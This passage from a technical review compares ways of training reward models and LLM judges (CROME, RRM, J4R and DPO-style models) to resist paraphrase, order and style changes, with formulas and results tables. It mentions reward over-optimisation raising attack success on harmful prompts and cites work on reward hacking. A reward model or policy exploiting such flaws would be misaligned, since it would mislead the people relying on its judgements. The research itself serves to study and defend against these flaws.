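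A second set of examples teaches it which differences to ignore. CROME takes two answers and attaches them to an unrelated question. Both are now irrelevant, so neither deserves to win, whatever their length or style. The training label is a tie, with the loss

$$L_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\right]$$

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. This loss is smallest, at about 0.69, when the gap is zero, and rises to 1.13 when the gap is 2. (The paper's printed equation subtracts the tie loss from the total, which would push the scores apart. The text states the opposite aim, so the sign appears to be a misprint.)

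The main baseline is RRM, an earlier method for robust reward model training, unrelated to the RRM-7B judge. Like CROME, it borrows answers from other questions. It labels a relevant answer as better than an irrelevant one and pairs of irrelevant answers as ties, but does not edit individual attributes. CROME and RRM both expand the dataset to about 3.5 times its original size, so the amount of data cannot easily explain a difference between them. The extra data could explain part of their advantage over standard training.

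Three variants of CROME replaced or supplemented the unrelated-question ties. One used paraphrases of the same answer. Another used the worse answer rewritten to match the better one's content but keep its original style, and labelled it a tie with the better answer. This variant did best on reWordBench, while the unrelated-question version did best on RewardBench. All the versions with ties did better than one trained only on changes in quality.

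### Bradley–Terry and pairwise models with the same training

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* applies each training method to two designs, a discriminative Bradley–Terry model and a generative pairwise model. Like the plain judge in GRAM, the pairwise model reads both answers and predicts "A" or "B". It writes no reasoning, so the comparison provides little evidence about judges that do.

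The next table gives results for models based on Gemma 2 9B, averaged over three training runs. The last column is accuracy on RewardBench minus accuracy on reWordBench, calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Design and training | UltraFeedback (familiar) | RewardBench | reWordBench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, standard | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| Bradley–Terry, RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% | 17.8 |
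| Bradley–Terry, CROME | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% | 15.7 |
| Pairwise, standard | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% | 21.3 |
| Pairwise, RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 |
| Pairwise, CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% | 15.1 |

With standard training, the pairwise model lost 3.6 points more than the Bradley–Terry model between the two benchmarks, but with CROME it lost half a point less. The pairwise design's apparent weakness therefore depended on the training.

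A generally better model also scores higher on reWordBench's transformed pairs, so a higher score there does not always mean greater robustness. RRM raised the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy by just over 4 points on both reWordBench and RewardBench, so the gap between the two scores stayed the same. CROME raised it by 8.3 points on reWordBench and 6.3 on RewardBench, so most of the reWordBench gain reflected general improvement. The pairwise model gained 12.7 points on reWordBench and 6.6 on RewardBench, so nearly half of its reWordBench gain came from losing less accuracy on the transformed pairs.

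These differences only approximate the drops in accuracy, because the two benchmarks average over different sets of pairs. The researchers also rebuilt reWordBench because its data was not public, and they used GPT-4o for the paraphrases, so their scores are comparable with one another but not with those Wu and colleagues report.

The two designs may not have received exactly the same RRM treatment. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) notes that RRM was built for a pairwise model, which handles ties naturally. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no label for a tie, so the researchers had to modify RRM substantially for Bradley–Terry training. CROME's tie loss works with either design.

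Results on other base models also show that training can narrow the gap between designs. On RewardBench, the standard pairwise model was 5.5 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model with Qwen2.5 7B but almost 12 points behind with Gemma 2 2B. After CROME training, the pairwise model was 2.3 points ahead with Qwen and 1.8 behind with Gemma. These figures come from single training runs and measure accuracy on original pairs, not robustness.

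CROME's gains also depend on which language model writes the new examples. With Gemma 3 27B in place of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the 9-billion-parameter pairwise model's score on reWordBench fell from 72.7 to 67.9 per cent. That was still above RRM's 64.7 per cent, but the drop erased more than a third of CROME's gain over standard training. Some of the benefit may therefore come from how well the stronger model identifies what makes an answer good.

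CROME also made the pairwise model better at choosing outputs. With 32 responses to choose from, GPT-4 preferred the CROME model's pick in 44.8 per cent of cases and the standard model's in 21.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. But both models were still subject to over-optimisation. As the number of candidate responses to harmful prompts grew from 2 to 32, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 32.8 to 42.1 per cent with the standard model and from 32.2 to 39.4 per cent with CROME.

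### Training generative judges for consistency

Work on generative judges has focused on response order. *J1* (2025) trains a judge by reinforcement learning, with a consistency reward that the judge receives only if it picks the better response in both orders.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, build consistency into the training algorithm. They start from group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model writes several outputs for one input and learns from how each output's reward compares with the group's average. Ordinary GRPO treats the two orders of a pair as unrelated inputs. The modified version compares each judgement both with all the judgements of that pair and with those made in the same order:

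$$A = \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{all}}}{\sigma_{\text{all}}} + \frac{R - \bar{R}_{\text{order}}}{\sigma_{\text{order}}}$$

Here R is the reward for one judgement, R̄ is an average reward and σ is a standard deviation (not the sigmoid function). The judgement becomes more likely when A is positive and less likely when A is negative.

Suppose the judge makes four judgements in each order, and all four are correct when the better response comes first but only one is correct when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO provides no training signal from the first four, because their rewards are identical. The modified version gives each of them a value of about 0.8. In the other order, it gives the correct judgement 2.5 and each wrong one −1.9. Training therefore puts the most weight on the correct judgement in the order where the judge usually fails.

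The resulting judge has 7 billion parameters and, according to Xu and colleagues, outperforms GPT-4o by 6.7 per cent on judging reasoning tasks. The algorithm could use any transformation that preserves the right verdict, and they mention paraphrasing as an example. But the judge was designed to resist changes in order, so its results do not show how well it handles rewording.

Other projects define consistency differently. *FairJudge* (2026) rewards judgements that stay stable across evaluation settings. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses a model's own consistency instead of human labels as a training signal, and reports gains of 1.3 and 1.6 points for two base models on standard benchmarks. These gains are at best indirect evidence of robustness to typos or paraphrases.

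In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) use changes that are closer to surface perturbations. They add misleading features to rejected responses, such as extra length, attractive formatting, a confident tone or a false citation, and train both discriminative and generative models to keep preferring the correct answer. For example, a rejected response that wrongly calls 0.11 greater than 0.9 might cite a made-up "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy".

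The researchers train the generative models with reinforcement learning and the discriminative models with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to separate good examples from bad ones. They report that both methods reduced bias while largely preserving general accuracy. Training can therefore help both families, but because the methods differ, the results don't show which family would benefit more from the same training.

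Research on discriminative models has dealt more directly with wording and layout. One example is the paraphrase penalty. Another is *DynaCF* (2026), which uses rules to change surface features of responses while preserving their main content, and uses the altered versions in Bradley–Terry training. No published study appears to have repeated Wu and colleagues' experiment with generative judges by training them on paraphrases and measuring the accuracy drop across many other transformations.

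### DPO-style models

Even less work exists on DPO-style models. An appendix to *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes adding a penalty to the DPO loss to encourage invariance. Responses are grouped by an irrelevant feature, such as length, and the penalty grows when the probability ratio π/π_ref is distributed differently across the groups. The paper does not test this method, and its experiments train a separate reward model instead. No published study appears to have trained a DPO-style reward model on paraphrases and then tested its rankings on reworded responses.

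The analysis in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* suggests what such training might do. In the Jupiter example, training the model to prefer "big" to "small" also lowered the score of "large". Suppose the training data also contained a pair with "large" preferred to "small". If both pairs count equally and the hidden states stay fixed, the same formula gives the following changes, up to a common factor.

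| Word being scored | Training on "big" over "small" | Training on "large" over "small" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| big | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
| large | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| small | −1.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| little | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

"Big" and "large" now rise equally, so the paraphrased pair corrects the error. But a good synonym that was in neither pair, such as "huge", would still tend to fall if the model had given it a high probability. Adding paraphrases to the training data might therefore help mainly with the words they contain. In a discriminative model, the benefit can extend to other words if similar answers have similar hidden states. This prediction applies only to a single training step on one-word answers, and training the whole network could give different results.

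### Training gains compared with differences between families

The next table compares the effect of training within a family with the differences between families. All figures are in percentage points of ranking accuracy on transformed pairs.

| What changed | Test | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard to regularised training, discriminative | reWordBench, four categories | −2.2 to +4.3 |
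| Standard to CROME training, discriminative | rebuilt reWordBench | +8.3 |
| Standard to CROME training, pairwise generative | rebuilt reWordBench | +12.7 |
| Discriminative to pairwise generative, standard training | rebuilt reWordBench | −1.5 |
| Discriminative to pairwise generative, CROME training | rebuilt reWordBench | +2.9 |
| Discriminative to "Yes"/"No" generative | paraphrased chat | −2.0 |
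| Discriminative to DPO-style | paraphrased chat | −10.8 |

For discriminative and simple generative models, training mattered more than the choice of family. In the CROME experiments, which use the same base model and test for both families, the better training method added roughly three to four times as much accuracy as the larger of the two gaps between families, though much of that gain was in general accuracy. The paraphrase penalty had a smaller effect on accuracy, about the size of the gaps between these two families.

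The 10.8-point disadvantage of DPO-style models, by contrast, is about as large as the gains from CROME. It comes from models that Razin and colleagues trained on only 2,000 pairs, without any treatment for robustness. CROME used 60,000 original pairs and many more synthetic ones. It is unknown whether similar training would close the gap or would improve both families equally and leave it unchanged.
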